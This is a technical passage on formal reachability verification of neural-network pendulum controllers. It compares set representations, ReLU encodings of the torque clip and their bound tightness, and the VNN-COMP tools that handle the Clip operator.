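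The same a appears in both formulas, so the zonotope keeps the link between leaning right and moving left. Repeating this gives the first row of the table, apart from a tiny error for the sine. That error and the error from each neuron that might switch each need a new, independent factor. The list of generators therefore grows, and the verifier occasionally has to merge some of them, which brings back a little wrapping. A zonotope is also convex and symmetric about its centre, so it fits badly when only part of the region saturates the motor. Polynomial zonotopes allow products of factors, such as a²b, so they can fit curved sets. Xie and Alanwar note that sums and products are exact in this representation, but a function such as the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation, always needs an added error term.

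Star sets handle switching better. A star set has the form of a zonotope, but its factors can be constrained by any list of linear inequalities, so a straight cut through a star leaves two stars. For the box in the one-step example, the verifier can cut along the line 20θ + 4ω = 2. On one side the motor is saturated and u = −2, and on the other side u = −20θ − 4ω. Each piece then has a single formula for the torque, so only the sine needs approximating. However, the number of pieces can double with every neuron that may switch. A variant that takes less computation keeps one star and over-approximates the neuron's output instead. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) offers the same choice between an exact union of many sets and one approximate set, using zonotopes whose factors obey linear equations.

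Hybrid zonotopes store all the pieces in one object by including factors that can only be −1 or 1. According to *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), each ReLU needs four ordinary generators, one binary generator and three constraints. A controller with 50 ReLUs therefore needs 200 ordinary generators, 50 binary generators and 150 constraints, and every pass through the loop adds more. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) applies hybrid zonotopes to an inverted pendulum. It builds one set containing every combination of state, torque and next state the plant allows, and another containing every state paired with the torque the network outputs for it. Joining the two sets on the shared torque gives a set that describes one closed-loop step and can be reused at every step. The controller's set is exact, so the over-approximation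 comes from the plant's nonlinear terms.

The last common representation, the Taylor model, describes a quantity by a polynomial plus an interval that contains the error. For example, when θ is between 0.1 and 0.2, sin θ is θ plus something between −0.00134 and −0.00016. The polynomial can keep the starting state as its variable through many steps, so every later angle, speed and torque is still a function of the starting state, apart from the error interval. A Taylor expansion requires derivatives, and a ReLU has none at zero, so *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) fits a Bernstein polynomial to the network instead. The fit needs only the network's values on a grid, and *ReachNN* bounds the error from how fast the network's output can change.

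Taylor expansions can also fail on wide sets. For the smooth function 1/(1 + 25x²) with x between −1 and 1, Xie and Alanwar find that a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times as wide as the true range. An enclosure built from Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole interval instead of its centre, is only 1.3 times as wide. On some closed loops, switching to Chebyshev polynomials turned an inconclusive result into a proof. Controllers with sharp sigmoids should gain more from the switch than a pendulum with a ReLU controller, which should gain much less than the example above. The sine in the pendulum's dynamics has none of the nearby complex singularities that cause the failure, and for such functions Xie and Alanwar predict only a constant-factor improvement.

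### Solving all the steps as one problem

Instead of computing a shape at each step, a verifier can unroll the loop and give a solver the constraints for every step at once. No intermediate box exists, so nothing is lost by drawing one. The usual form is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU y = max(0, v) whose input lies between −p and q, a variable z that is 0 or 1 records whether the neuron is on:

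y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ qz, y ≤ v + p(1 − z).

If z = 1, these constraints force y = v, and if z = 0, they force y = 0. Solvers of this kind cannot accept a sine function, so *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) encloses it between two piecewise-linear curves. The solver can then find the largest and smallest angles at step k, or search directly for a run that violates the requirement.

Solving for many steps at once is slow because of the number of on-off choices. A controller with 50 ReLUs unrolled for 25 steps has 1,250 of them, before counting those for the sine. Sidrane and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches. After each step they compute a quick box, which they need anyway to find the range over which to bound the sine. At selected steps they solve for several steps together and restart from the tighter result. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*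 (2026) still uses their names for the two modes, "concrete" for one step at a time and "symbolic" for several at once.

The pendulum in their experiments has a point mass on a weightless rod and a time step of 0.1 seconds, and its equations do not clip the torque. For every start with θ between 1 and 1.2 and ω between 0 and 0.2, the angle had to stay above −0.2167 rad for 25 steps. One-step boxes were too loose to prove this. Joint solutions at steps 10, 20 and 25 proved it in 99 seconds, and the direct search for a violation took 77 seconds. dReal, the general-purpose solver, had not finished after 12 hours. The star-set tool NNV finished in 483 seconds without a proof, and its sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude wider than OVERT's over the first 20 steps. The comparison with NNV deserves some caution because Sidrane and colleagues had to add discrete-time support to NNV themselves,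 and they let neither tool split the starting region, although splitting would have helped both.

For a controller with two layers of 50 neurons, the mixed approach took just under 12 minutes, compared with less than 4 for one-step boxes alone. The extra time is modest for a proof, but the time needed to compute a joint solution rises quickly with the number of steps it covers.

α,β-CROWN's branch and bound divides the problem differently. A mixed-integer solver branches on neurons, whereas α,β-CROWN can branch on the starting region, which for the pendulum has two dimensions however many steps the unrolled graph contains. It first searches for a counterexample, then bounds the whole region, and splits whatever remains undecided, handling tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. One of its rules for choosing a cut multiplies each variable's coefficient in the linear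 bound by the width of its range. In the one-step example this gives 0.914 × 0.2 = 0.18 for ω and 0.321 × 0.1 = 0.03 for θ, so it would cut ω. Small boxes do not remove the difficulty of long runs, because the relaxations in a deep graph still compound from one step to the next.

### Between two control steps

The analysis so far treats time as a sequence of steps, which is exact for the Gymnasium simulator. A real rod also moves between steps, while the motor holds its last torque. Take a rod at θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 with a torque of −2. In the simulator, the next angle is 0.1975. Under the differential equation, the rod rises to about 0.2017 at 0.033 seconds into the step and is still at 0.2012 when the step ends. A limit of 0.2 rad therefore holds at both ends of the simulated step but fails for the continuous motion. For this reason, Sidrane and colleagues chose not to compare their tool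 with continuous-time tools, which solve a different problem.

For continuous time, the verifier computes flowpipes, sets that contain every state the system passes through during a short interval of time. In the cycle Huang and colleagues describe, the verifier bounds the torque from the states at the start of the control step, holds it fixed, computes a chain of flowpipes across the step, and uses the end of the last one as the next starting set. To compute each flowpipe, it uses the fact that a solution of the differential equation equals its starting state plus the integral of its rate of change. The verifier guesses a polynomial and an error interval for the motion and substitutes them into that integral. If the resulting error lies inside the guessed interval, the guess contains every true solution. If not, the verifier widens the interval and tries again.

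A proof about a discrete map can be similarly extended to cover continuous motion. Xie and Alanwar, whose own proofs concern a discrete map, list the two additions needed: a bound on the difference between the map and the true motion at the end of each step, and an enclosure of the states between steps.

Shen and Chou (2026) observe in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* that earlier tools combining Taylor models with CROWN convert the states to intervals before passing them to the network, which discards the link between torque and state at every control step. Shen and Chou keep the link by requiring CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. The torque then becomes a linear Taylor model in the same variables as the state, and the flowpipe calculation treats it as an extra state variable with zero rate of change.

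### Faster and differentiable reachability

Shen and Chou also designed their method for graphics processors. They limit the polynomials to linear terms and a few quadratic ones, so that every set takes the same amount of memory and the processor can handle many sets at once. In discrete time, with a randomly initialised network as the plant, their method was about 100 times faster than a CROWN calculation that bounds all the steps jointly. CROWN's sets were slightly tighter, as expected, since the faster method encloses the set in a box again after each step. For a quadrotor in continuous time, the interval tool immrax was slightly faster than their method, but up to 95 per cent of immrax's sets grew without bound.

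The method is fast enough to make splitting the input practical. In one of their tests, dividing the input into eight parts reduced the volume of the computed set from 91.9 to 27.6 and increased the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Long runs remain hard. On the continuous-time quadrotor, the median computed volume was 1.9 times a sampled estimate at the standard horizon and 18.6 times at five times that length. These medians exclude runs that produced infinite sets, which made up 42 per cent of the runs at the longer horizon. Eight-way splitting lowered the longer-horizon figures to 6.2 times and 24 per cent.

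The calculation is also differentiable, so a program can work out how a small change in the network's weights would change the size of the computed sets. Shen and Chou use this during training, adding a penalty for large sets to the usual score. On a quadrotor and an object-pushing task, the resulting networks performed slightly worse in ordinary runs but had much tighter reachable sets. If the bounds for a pendulum controller are too loose to prove a requirement, the designer can therefore train a controller with tighter bounds instead of trying to improve the verifier.

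## What does a clip operation do to the mathematics?

The clip operation returns the lower limit if v is below it, the upper limit if v is above it, and v itself in between. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) defines the same function under the name "clamp" and makes it the last operation in its controller. With the pendulum's torque limits, the graph is flat at −2, rises with slope 1 from v = −2 to v = 2, and is flat again at 2. The three pieces meet at two corners, so the function is continuous and piecewise linear. Clipping also never increases the difference between two network outputs, so if they differ by 0.5, the torques differ by at most 0.5.

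A ReLU network, like a clip, is continuous and piecewise linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur rely on the fact that applying one piecewise-linear function to the result of another gives a piecewise-linear function, so a ReLU network followed by a clip is still continuous and piecewise linear. For the controller N(θ, ω) = −20θ − 4ω, the clip divides the plane of states along the parallel lines 20θ + 4ω = 2 and 20θ + 4ω = −2, and the torque follows a single linear formula in each of the three resulting regions. A ReLU verifier can handle this in principle, but in practice the tightness of its bounds depends on how the clip is encoded.

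### Two exact rewritings

Two ReLUs are enough to reproduce a clip exactly. The parallel form applies both of them to v:

clip(v, −2, 2) = −2 + ReLU(v + 2) − ReLU(v − 2)

Clipping v to the range [−2, 2] is the same as computing −2 + ReLU(v + 2) − ReLU(v − 2). When v is below −2, both ReLUs return zero, so the result is −2. When v is between −2 and 2, only ReLU(v + 2) is active, and the result is v. When v is above 2, ReLU(v − 2) cancels any further increase, so the result stays at 2.

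The nested form applies one ReLU to the result of the other:

clip(v, −2, 2) = 2 − ReLU(4 − ReLU(v + 2))

If v = −3, the inner ReLU returns 0, the outer one returns 4, and the result is −2. If v = 1, they return 3 and 1, and the result is 1. If v = 3, they return 5 and 0, and the result is 2.

Control researchers have tended to use the nested form. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) attaches it to the network as two extra layers, and Dai and colleagues use the same formula. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) describes the clip as two ReLUs joined together, one inverted. It adds the clip to the network by subtracting the lower limit from the last layer's constants, then appending a ReLU, a linear layer, another ReLU and another linear layer. The rest of the network can use any activation function.

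### Equal functions, unequal bounds

Suppose a verifier knows only that the network's output v lies between −4 and 4. The torque then lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic on the parallel form does not find this:

- ReLU(v + 2) lies between 0 and 6.
- ReLU(v − 2) lies between 0 and 2.
- The smallest possible result is −2 + 0 − 2 = −4, and the largest is −2 + 6 − 0 = 4.

The calculated torque range, −4 to 4, is the same as the range of v, so the torque limit has no effect on the result. A torque of 4 would require v to be 4 in one ReLU and at most 2 in the other at the same time.

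On the nested form, the same arithmetic gives the right answer:

- ReLU(v + 2) lies between 0 and 6.
- 4 − ReLU(v + 2) lies between −2 and 4, so the outer ReLU returns a value between 0 and 4.
- The result lies between 2 − 4 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that interval arithmetic is exact for the nested form on every input interval. The inner ReLU cuts at the lower limit and the outer one at the upper limit, and interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each. The parallel form relies on two terms cancelling, which interval arithmetic can miss because it doesn't track how quantities vary together.

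Better relaxations narrow the gap without closing it. The triangle relaxation gives each ReLU the same upper line as CROWN but keeps two lower lines at once, with slopes 0 and 1. In the parallel form, this gives an upper line of 0.75v + 3 for ReLU(v + 2). The largest possible torque combines that line with the lower lines for ReLU(v − 2):

clip(v, −2, 2) ≤ −2 + (0.75v + 3) − max(0, v − 2) = 1 + 0.75v − max(0, v − 2)

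The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 2.5 at v = 2. The lower bound is the mirror image, so the parallel form allows torques from −2.5 to 2.5. At v = 0, the true torque is 0, but the parallel form allows any value from −1 to 1.

For the nested form, let y be the inner ReLU's output, which lies between max(0, v + 2) and 0.75v + 3. The outer ReLU's input, 4 − y, lies between −2 and 4, so its output is at most (2/3)(4 − y + 2) = 4 − (2/3)y and at least max(0, 4 − y). Subtracting from 2 gives

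−2 + (2/3)y ≤ clip(v, −2, 2) ≤ min(2, y − 2).

At v = 0, y lies between 2 and 3, so the torque lies between −2/3 and 1.

A verifier that treats the clip as one function can do better than either. The tightest upper bound made of straight lines follows (2/3)v + 2/3 from (−4, −2) to the corner at (2, 2), then stays at 2. The lower bound is its mirror image, so at v = 0 the output is bounded between −2/3 and 2/3.

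| Form and method | Torque range for v from −4 to 4 | Torques allowed at v = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel, intervals | −4 to 4 | −4 to 4 |
| Nested, intervals | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| Parallel, triangle for each ReLU | −2.5 to 2.5 | −1 to 1 |
| Nested, triangle for each ReLU | −2 to 2 | −2/3 to 1 |
| Clip as a single function | −2 to 2 | −2/3 to 2/3 |

The nested form gives the tightest possible lower bound but a loose upper bound. Its mirror image, −2 + ReLU(4 − ReLU(2 − v)), does the reverse, so a verifier that includes both versions gets the best bound on each side. Relaxing the two ReLUs of the parallel form jointly also gives the best bounds. Baader and colleagues show that for any continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable, some network with a single layer of ReLUs gets exact bounds with joint relaxation.

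This analysis assumes fixed torque limits. If a motor's maximum torque fell as its speed rose, the controller would have to take the minimum of two varying numbers, and rewriting might not help. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers always gives exact bounds when its ReLUs are relaxed one at a time. For example, when x and y are between 0 and 1, this relaxation gives y + ReLU(x − y) an upper bound of 1.5, although the maximum never exceeds 1. The same result holds for the minimum, because min(x, y) = −max(−x, −y).

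### Keeping the limit or keeping the slope

CROWN has to choose one slope for each ReLU's lower line, and for a clip this choice can determine whether the computed bounds stay within the torque limits. In the nested form, again with v between −4 and 4, giving the outer ReLU's lower line slope 1 makes the upper bound on the torque y − 2. This is at most 0.75v + 1, which reaches 4 at v = 4. With slope 0, the upper bound is 2. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* tells users to give both added ReLUs a lower line of slope zero, so that no value exceeds the control limits. It also warns that the added ReLUs make the bounds looser, because the verifier has to relax them as well.

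The recipe does not mention that its zero slopes remove the bounds' dependence on the state. With v between −4 and 4, they give constant bounds of −2 and 2. These match the motor's limits, but the verifier can no longer use the link between lean and push that proved the one-step requirement without splitting the box. No single upper line can both slope upwards and stay within the motor's limit, because it has to be at least 2 at v = 2 and would therefore be above 2 at v = 4. The verifier has to keep two lines, or compute the bounds twice and use whichever set is better for each requirement.

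The conflict is milder if v can reach only one limit. In the one-step example, v lies between −4.4 and −1.6. The upper line, −1.371 + v/7, slopes and stays within the limits, and only the lower bound is flat, at −2.

Clipping the linear bounds that CROWN computes, instead of changing the network, would give valid bounds because clip never decreases as its input grows. But the clipped bounds are no longer linear, and *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* points out that they can make the optimisation problem for the next state non-convex, which rules out the fast solvers the method relies on.

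### How many cases there are

The Gymnasium pendulum clips both the torque and the speed in every control step. Each clip has three cases, so one step has up to nine combinations and 20 steps have up to 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, which is too many for a verifier to examine one by one.

Bounds usually rule out nearly all of the combinations. *SART* (2026) sorts ReLUs by the range of their input. The output equals the input if the range is entirely positive and is zero if the range is entirely negative, so only a range that includes both signs leaves two cases. In the one-step example, the torque clip can reach its lower limit but not its upper one, and the new speed is between −0.325 and 0.009 before its clip, well within the limit of 8, so two of the nine combinations remain.

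Over a longer run, the pendulum's motion rules out more combinations. If the speed clip never acts, 3²⁰ combinations remain over 20 steps, about 3.5 billion. If every run also saturates the motor only during an initial stretch, always at the same limit, just 21 patterns occur, one for each length of that stretch from 0 to 20 steps. The verifier isn't given this pattern in advance, so it has to prove that the other combinations contradict the equations of motion, which takes longer when the bounds are loose.

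The clips also add little to what the network already contributes: four ReLUs per step, next to the 50 of a small controller.

Dividing a problem by cases can even help, because each case tells the verifier something about the state. In the one-step example, which interval arithmetic could not prove on the whole box, it is enough to treat saturation as a separate case:

- If the motor is saturated, u = −2, and ω′ is at most 0.1 + 0.05 (2.98 − 6) = −0.051.
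- If it is not, then 20θ + 4ω ≤ 2. Since ω is at least −0.1, θ is at most 0.12, and since θ is at least 0.1, ω is at most 0. The torque is still at most −1.6, so ω′ is at most 0 + 0.05 (1.80 − 4.8) = −0.150.

Both limits are negative, which proves the requirement. In the unsaturated case, the condition shrank the box to a tenth of its area before the verifier computed anything about the motion. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) builds this shrinking into branch and bound. It turns a decision about a ReLU into a linear constraint on the input, then computes the smallest box containing the inputs that satisfy it. The paper calls this domain clipping, but the method is unrelated to the controller's clip operation. It cuts a region of inputs and works whether or not the controller contains a clip.

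### The mixed-integer encoding

The mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU, applied twice, also encodes a clip. For the nested form with v between −4 and 4, let y₁ = ReLU(v + 2) and y₂ = ReLU(4 − y₁), and let z₁ and z₂ be the 0-or-1 variables that record whether each ReLU is on. The torque u then satisfies

y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ v + 2, y₁ ≤ 6z₁, y₁ ≤ v + 2 + 2(1 − z₁)

y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 4 − y₁, y₂ ≤ 4z₂, y₂ ≤ 4 − y₁ + 2(1 − z₂)

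u = 2 − y₂.

If z₁ = 0, then y₁ = 0 and v is at most −2. The outer ReLU's input is then 4, so z₂ must be 1, because z₂ = 0 would require y₂ to be both 0 and at least 4. This gives u = −2. If both variables are 1, then y₁ = v + 2, y₂ = 2 − v and u = v. If z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, then y₂ = 0, v is at least 2 and u = 2. The encoding therefore has exactly the three cases of the clip.

The constants 6, 2, 4 and 2 come from the bounds on each ReLU's input, so the verifier must compute those bounds, by interval arithmetic or a tighter method, before it can write the constraints. Akinwande and colleagues use separate constants for the lower and upper bounds, as here. *SART* gives a version with a single constant M, the larger of the two in absolute value. Both versions are exact when z₁ and z₂ are whole numbers, but solvers typically begin by letting these variables take any value from 0 to 1. With separate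 constants, this gives the triangle relaxation, which at v = 0 allows torques from −2/3 to 1. With M = 6 for the inner ReLU and M = 4 for the outer one, the relaxation allows torques from −1 to 2. According to *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020), tight bounds matter in practice because they let branch and bound discard cases sooner.

Solving such programs is NP-hard, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes, so no known method is fast on every instance. Dai and colleagues, who encode their clamp through the nested form, say that the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables, but that in practice the solver explores far fewer combinations. They still name the solver as the main obstacle to larger systems. Writing the clip with ReLUs is convenient but not necessary,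 because *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) observes that its encoding extends to piecewise-linear activation functions in general.

### Flat pieces and the search for counterexamples

According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample using projected gradient descent, the usual method. The program starts from a large batch of candidate states and calculates the small change to each that would most reduce the margin by which the requirement holds. It makes that change, moves the state back into the input region if it has left, and repeats.

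The direction comes from slopes, and a clip's slope is zero whenever it returns a limit. For the pendulum, as long as the speed clip does not act, the effect of the angle on the next speed is

∂ω′/∂θ = 0.05 (15 cos θ + 3s ∂N/∂θ),

where s is 1 if the motor is unsaturated and 0 if it is saturated. With N = −20θ − 4ω, this is about −2.25 just before the motor saturates and about 0.75 just after. The search still has a direction to follow in the saturated region, but it comes entirely from gravity, as if the motor were applying a fixed torque. The network has no influence on it.

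Clipping can hide a fault from the search. For example, a network might output about −10 over most of a region where it should push the rod back, but +1 in a small patch. If the requirement is only that the torque be negative, every candidate outside the patch and its immediate surroundings has zero slope and never moves, even if the unclipped output rises steadily towards the patch. In the closed loop, candidates do move, but gravity may lead them away from the patch. The speed clip is worse because when it returns 8, the next state is (θ + 0.4, 8) whatever the torque and the previous speed were, so the search gets no information about either.

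A failed search for a counterexample does not make the verifier unsound, because it reports a proof only when its bounds support one. The failure does waste time if a counterexample exists, since no bound can then prove the requirement and the program keeps splitting boxes until it finds the counterexample or runs out of time. Li and colleagues mention that α,β-CROWN also searches inside the smaller boxes, which gives the search new starting points. Another remedy is to give the flat pieces a slight slope during the search only. Because the altered function is wrong, each candidate is then run through the true clip to rule out false counterexamples. A mixed-integer solver needs no slopes, and the one Dai and colleagues use returns the state with the largest violation, along with others it finds on the way.

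### What the torque limit gives back

A clip also limits how much the motor can change the angular velocity ω. The torque u adds 0.15u to ω in each step, so it can change ω by at most 0.3 rad/s in either direction. The control term therefore widens the enclosure of ω by at most 0.6 rad/s per step, however poor the bounds on the network are.

The effect shows in the earlier example in which the rod starts within 0.01 rad and 0.01 rad/s of upright and the verifier bounds the torque separately from the state. The table gives the limits on either side of zero, leaving out the speed clip:

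| Step | With the torque limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.063 rad, 0.58 rad/s | 0.063 rad, 0.58 rad/s |
| 7 | 0.26 rad, 1.7 rad/s | 0.47 rad, 4.6 rad/s |
| 10 | 0.69 rad, 3.5 rad/s | 3.6 rad, 35 rad/s |

Interval arithmetic loses the torque limit when applied to the parallel form, so it also produces the right-hand column. A verifier that uses the nested form gets the middle column for the same controller. But keeping the limit delays the box passing 0.4 rad by only two steps, from step 7 to step 9, because near the top gravity alone multiplies a deviation by about 1.2 at every step, which the limit does not change.

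The torque limit alone can be enough to prove a requirement that covers only a few steps. Suppose the rod starts with θ and ω both between −0.1 and 0.1. If the motor applies full torque in the worst direction from the start, the rod leans 0.32 rad after four steps and 0.43 rad after five. Every controller with this motor, even one with random weights, therefore keeps the rod within 0.4 rad for four steps, and the verifier does not need to analyze the network. The verifier can also ignore the network at a step where the whole set of states saturates the motor at the same limit, because the torque is then a known constant and errors from relaxing the neurons do not affect that step.

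The torque limit is also useful when a verifier works backwards from a goal region. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* does this for linear plants. It first uses the control limits alone to bound the states from which some permitted control would reach the goal in one step, then relaxes the network over that region. For the pendulum with the goal |θ| ≤ 0.05 and |ω| ≤ 0.1, these states have an angle within 0.055 rad of zero and a speed of at most 0.44 rad/s. Without a torque limit, any speed would qualify, so the verifier would have no finite region on which to bound the network.

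## Why do many verifiers not support clip, and are the substitutes sound?

Verifiers that reject a controller because it contains a clip usually do so because nobody has written the code to handle one. Bounding a clip is mathematically only a little harder than bounding a ReLU, and easier than bounding a sine. But a verifier reads an ONNX file as a graph of operators, such as Gemm (a matrix multiplication with constants added), Relu, Sin and Clip, and it needs separate code for each. A single unsupported operator can prevent it from analysing any of the file.

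### What a tool needs for each operator

A parsing rule recognises the operator and finds its settings. This is harder for Clip because ONNX has changed where the limits go. Before version 11 of the operator set, they are attributes, which are fixed numbers inside the Clip node. From version 11 on, they are optional inputs, which can come from constants elsewhere in the file or from another operator. A tool that handles only the old format may reject the new one. It could also find no attributes and use the old default limits of about ±3.4 × 10³⁸, which would make it analyse the controller as if the clip were not there. Limits supplied as inputs can also vary, for example with the motor's speed, and a tool may accept only constant ones.

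A bounding rule computes bounds on an operator's output from bounds on its input. For intervals, the rule only has to clip both endpoints. For zonotopes, it needs a straight line and an error term. If the network's output v lies between −4.4 and −1.6 and the torque limits are ±2, the rule gives a torque of u = v/7 − 1.543, plus or minus 0.171. The crudest sound rule is that the torque lies somewhere between −2 and 2. This takes one line of code, but it loses the relationship between the pendulum's angle and the torque.

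Tools that use branch and bound may also need a rule for splitting clip. A ReLU has two cases and a clip has three, so a search tree with two branches per neuron has to split a clip twice, once at each limit. Without such a rule, a tool remains sound but may return "unknown" more often. For the pendulum, it can split the ranges of θ and ω instead.

Many tools support only the most common operators. The VNN-COMP reports reproduce each team's description of its own tool, and Ladner and colleagues list Bright as supporting fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that NeVer2 handled only feed-forward networks with ReLU layers. Some guarantees are also limited to ReLU. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's team calls the tool complete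 for ReLU-based networks, so a file with a Clip operator may fall outside that claim even if PyRAT can read it.

Developers have little reason to add Clip for the competition. Ladner and colleagues' overview lists the operators of 25 benchmarks, and Clip appears in only one. A team that misses that benchmark loses 100 of the 600 points available in the extended track and none in the regular track.

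### Which tools handle Clip

The benchmark with Clip is CCTSDB-YOLO, whose networks detect traffic signs in images. It has 39 instances, each a network paired with a property and a time limit. In 2025 and 2026 it was in the extended track, which holds benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted to put in the regular track. The table combines results from the reports by Kaulen and colleagues and by Ladner and colleagues with the teams' own lists of the benchmarks they entered.

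| Tool | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 39 of 39 | 39 of 39 |
| PyRAT | 39 of 39 | 39 of 39 |
| NNV | Not on its entry list | 39 of 39 |
| Vibecheck | Did not compete | 39 of 39 |
| n2v | Did not compete | Entered, no result |
| CORA, NeuralSAT, nnenum | Not on their entry lists | Not on their entry lists |
| Marabou | Did not compete | Did not compete |

α,β-CROWN and PyRAT have therefore handled files with Clip since at least 2025, and NNV since at least 2026. The results show less about how well these tools bound a clip. Each successful tool found 28 counterexamples and 11 proofs, and a tool can find a counterexample simply by running the network on many inputs. The proofs are better evidence, but the benchmark has only two effective inputs, so a tool could split their ranges finely and succeed with loose bounds. Neither report describes the benchmark, so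 it is unclear where the clips are in these networks or whether they ever reach their limits.

The competition does not settle whether CORA, NeuralSAT and nnenum support clip, because the CCTSDB-YOLO networks also contain convolutions, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and MaxPool, which takes the largest of several values. MaxPool alone probably did not keep NeuralSAT and nnenum out of this benchmark, because each has solved 15 of the 18 instances of VGGNet16, which has max-pooling layers. Residual connections may explain nnenum's absence, since its team reported adding some support for them only in 2026. NeuralSAT's list includes only the regular track in both years, although the 2025 results also include it on two other extended-track benchmarks.

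NNV's 2026 list is also incomplete, because it omits CCTSDB-YOLO even though NNV solved every instance. The same Vanderbilt University group entered n2v, a Python successor to NNV, in all the benchmarks, but n2v has no result on this one. The two tools share their main methods, so the difference is probably due to the code or the running time.

Marabou last competed in 2024. Brix and colleagues report its team's statement that the tool supports linear, piecewise-linear and nonlinear operations. A clip is piecewise linear, so Marabou's method should cover it, but its ONNX reader may not accept the operator.

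Vibecheck is the best evidence that the obstacle to supporting clip is software engineering. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It solved every CCTSDB-YOLO instance and came second in both tracks. Adding one operator to an existing verifier should therefore not take long.

The new code must also be correct, which is harder to establish. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou was unsound on networks with softmax and bilinear operations. The optimisation program that Marabou used could report that no solution existed where counterexamples were expected. A competition can miss such a fault. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of a vision-transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's creators had removed most instances with counterexamples, and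 they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. CCTSDB-YOLO is a better check because a tool that reported false proofs would probably have contradicted some of the 28 counterexamples.

A designer can also test a particular version of a tool with a file that contains only clip(v, −2, 2). If v ranges from −4 to −3 and the query is whether the output can be at least −2.5, the correct answer is "satisfiable", because the output is always −2. A tool that ignores the clip computes an output between −4 and −3 and returns "unsatisfiable", which is a false proof.

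### A benchmark rebuilt from ReLUs

Benchmark authors can avoid an unsupported operator by changing the problem. The α,β-CROWN team did this with LSNC, a benchmark about proving that a neural-network controller stabilises a system. The new version, LSNC-ReLU, is the flying-robot benchmark with ring-shaped regions. It replaces the trigonometric equations of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane with a small ReLU network, so ReLU is the only nonlinear operator left in the file.

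A tool limited to ReLU cannot read the version with trigonometric functions, whereas it can read LSNC-ReLU. But in 2025 only α,β-CROWN had any results on the new version, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples for its 80 instances. In 2026 LSNC-ReLU moved to the regular track, and Ladner and colleagues report four tools with correct results:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 |
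| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 |

NeuralSAT and n2v also entered and have no result. All these tools handle ReLU, and the benchmark is small, with 275 parameters and six inputs. The difficulty must come from something else, perhaps the time limit, which averages about 27 seconds per instance, or the ring-shaped regions. To bound the system's behaviour on a ring, a tool must account for the computed value V that defines the ring.

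LSNC-ReLU shows that rewriting a problem in a form every tool can read may leave most tools unable to prove it. This is not direct evidence about clip, because the published description mentions only the removal of other nonlinear functions.

### Rewriting the clip in ReLUs

If a verifier does not support Clip, the safest substitute is to write it as two ReLUs. The rewritten controller computes the same torque for every state, so any proof or counterexample also applies to the original. Tools that are complete for ReLU networks remain complete for the rewritten controller, provided the rest of the file contains only operations that their guarantee covers.

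The equality holds for exact real numbers, but rounding can make it fail in the parallel form, −2 + ReLU(v + 2) − ReLU(v − 2). In single precision, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding or subtracting 2 has no effect. If v is 100 million and the program adds the terms from left to right, the result is 0 instead of 2. The nested form, 2 − ReLU(4 − ReLU(v + 2)), still gives 2. A working pendulum controller would never output a number that large, but the nested form avoids the problem and also gives tighter bounds.

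The rewrite can also contain an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong limit or a missing factor. Comparing the old and new files' outputs on the same inputs, including some beyond each limit, should reveal it.

### Replacing the clip with tanh

Some designers replace the clip with a smooth function that levels off, such as 2 tanh(v/2). Like the clip, it has slope 1 at zero and approaches −2 and 2. But the two functions differ, most of all at the clip's corners, v = ±2. At v = 2 the clip returns 2, while 2 tanh(v/2) returns about 1.52.

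For the controller N(θ, ω) = −20θ − 4ω and a rod at rest at 0.1 rad, clipping gives a torque of −2 N m and a speed of −0.225 rad/s after one step. Replacing the clip with tanh gives a torque of −1.52 N m and a speed of −0.154 rad/s. Because the two controllers move the rod differently, a proof about one does not apply to the other.

The substitution is sound if the tanh controller is also the one that runs on the motor. Its output always lies between −2 and 2, so the motor's limit never changes it and the designer can leave the Clip operator out of the file. Training the network with the tanh in place works best, because adding it afterwards reduces every torque near the limit.

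If the deployed controller has to keep its clip, the designer can treat the difference between the clip and 2 tanh(v/2) as an unknown error. That difference is never more than 0.48, so a proof that allows any torque within 0.48 of the tanh controller's output also covers the clipped controller. The allowance adds as much as 0.072 rad/s of uncertainty to the speed at each step, which may be too much for the requirement. Tanh also doesn't help with a tool that supports only ReLU. α,β-CROWN's team lists tanh among the functions it supports, but Bright and NeVer2 would reject both tanh and the clip.

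### Replacing the plant with a learned network

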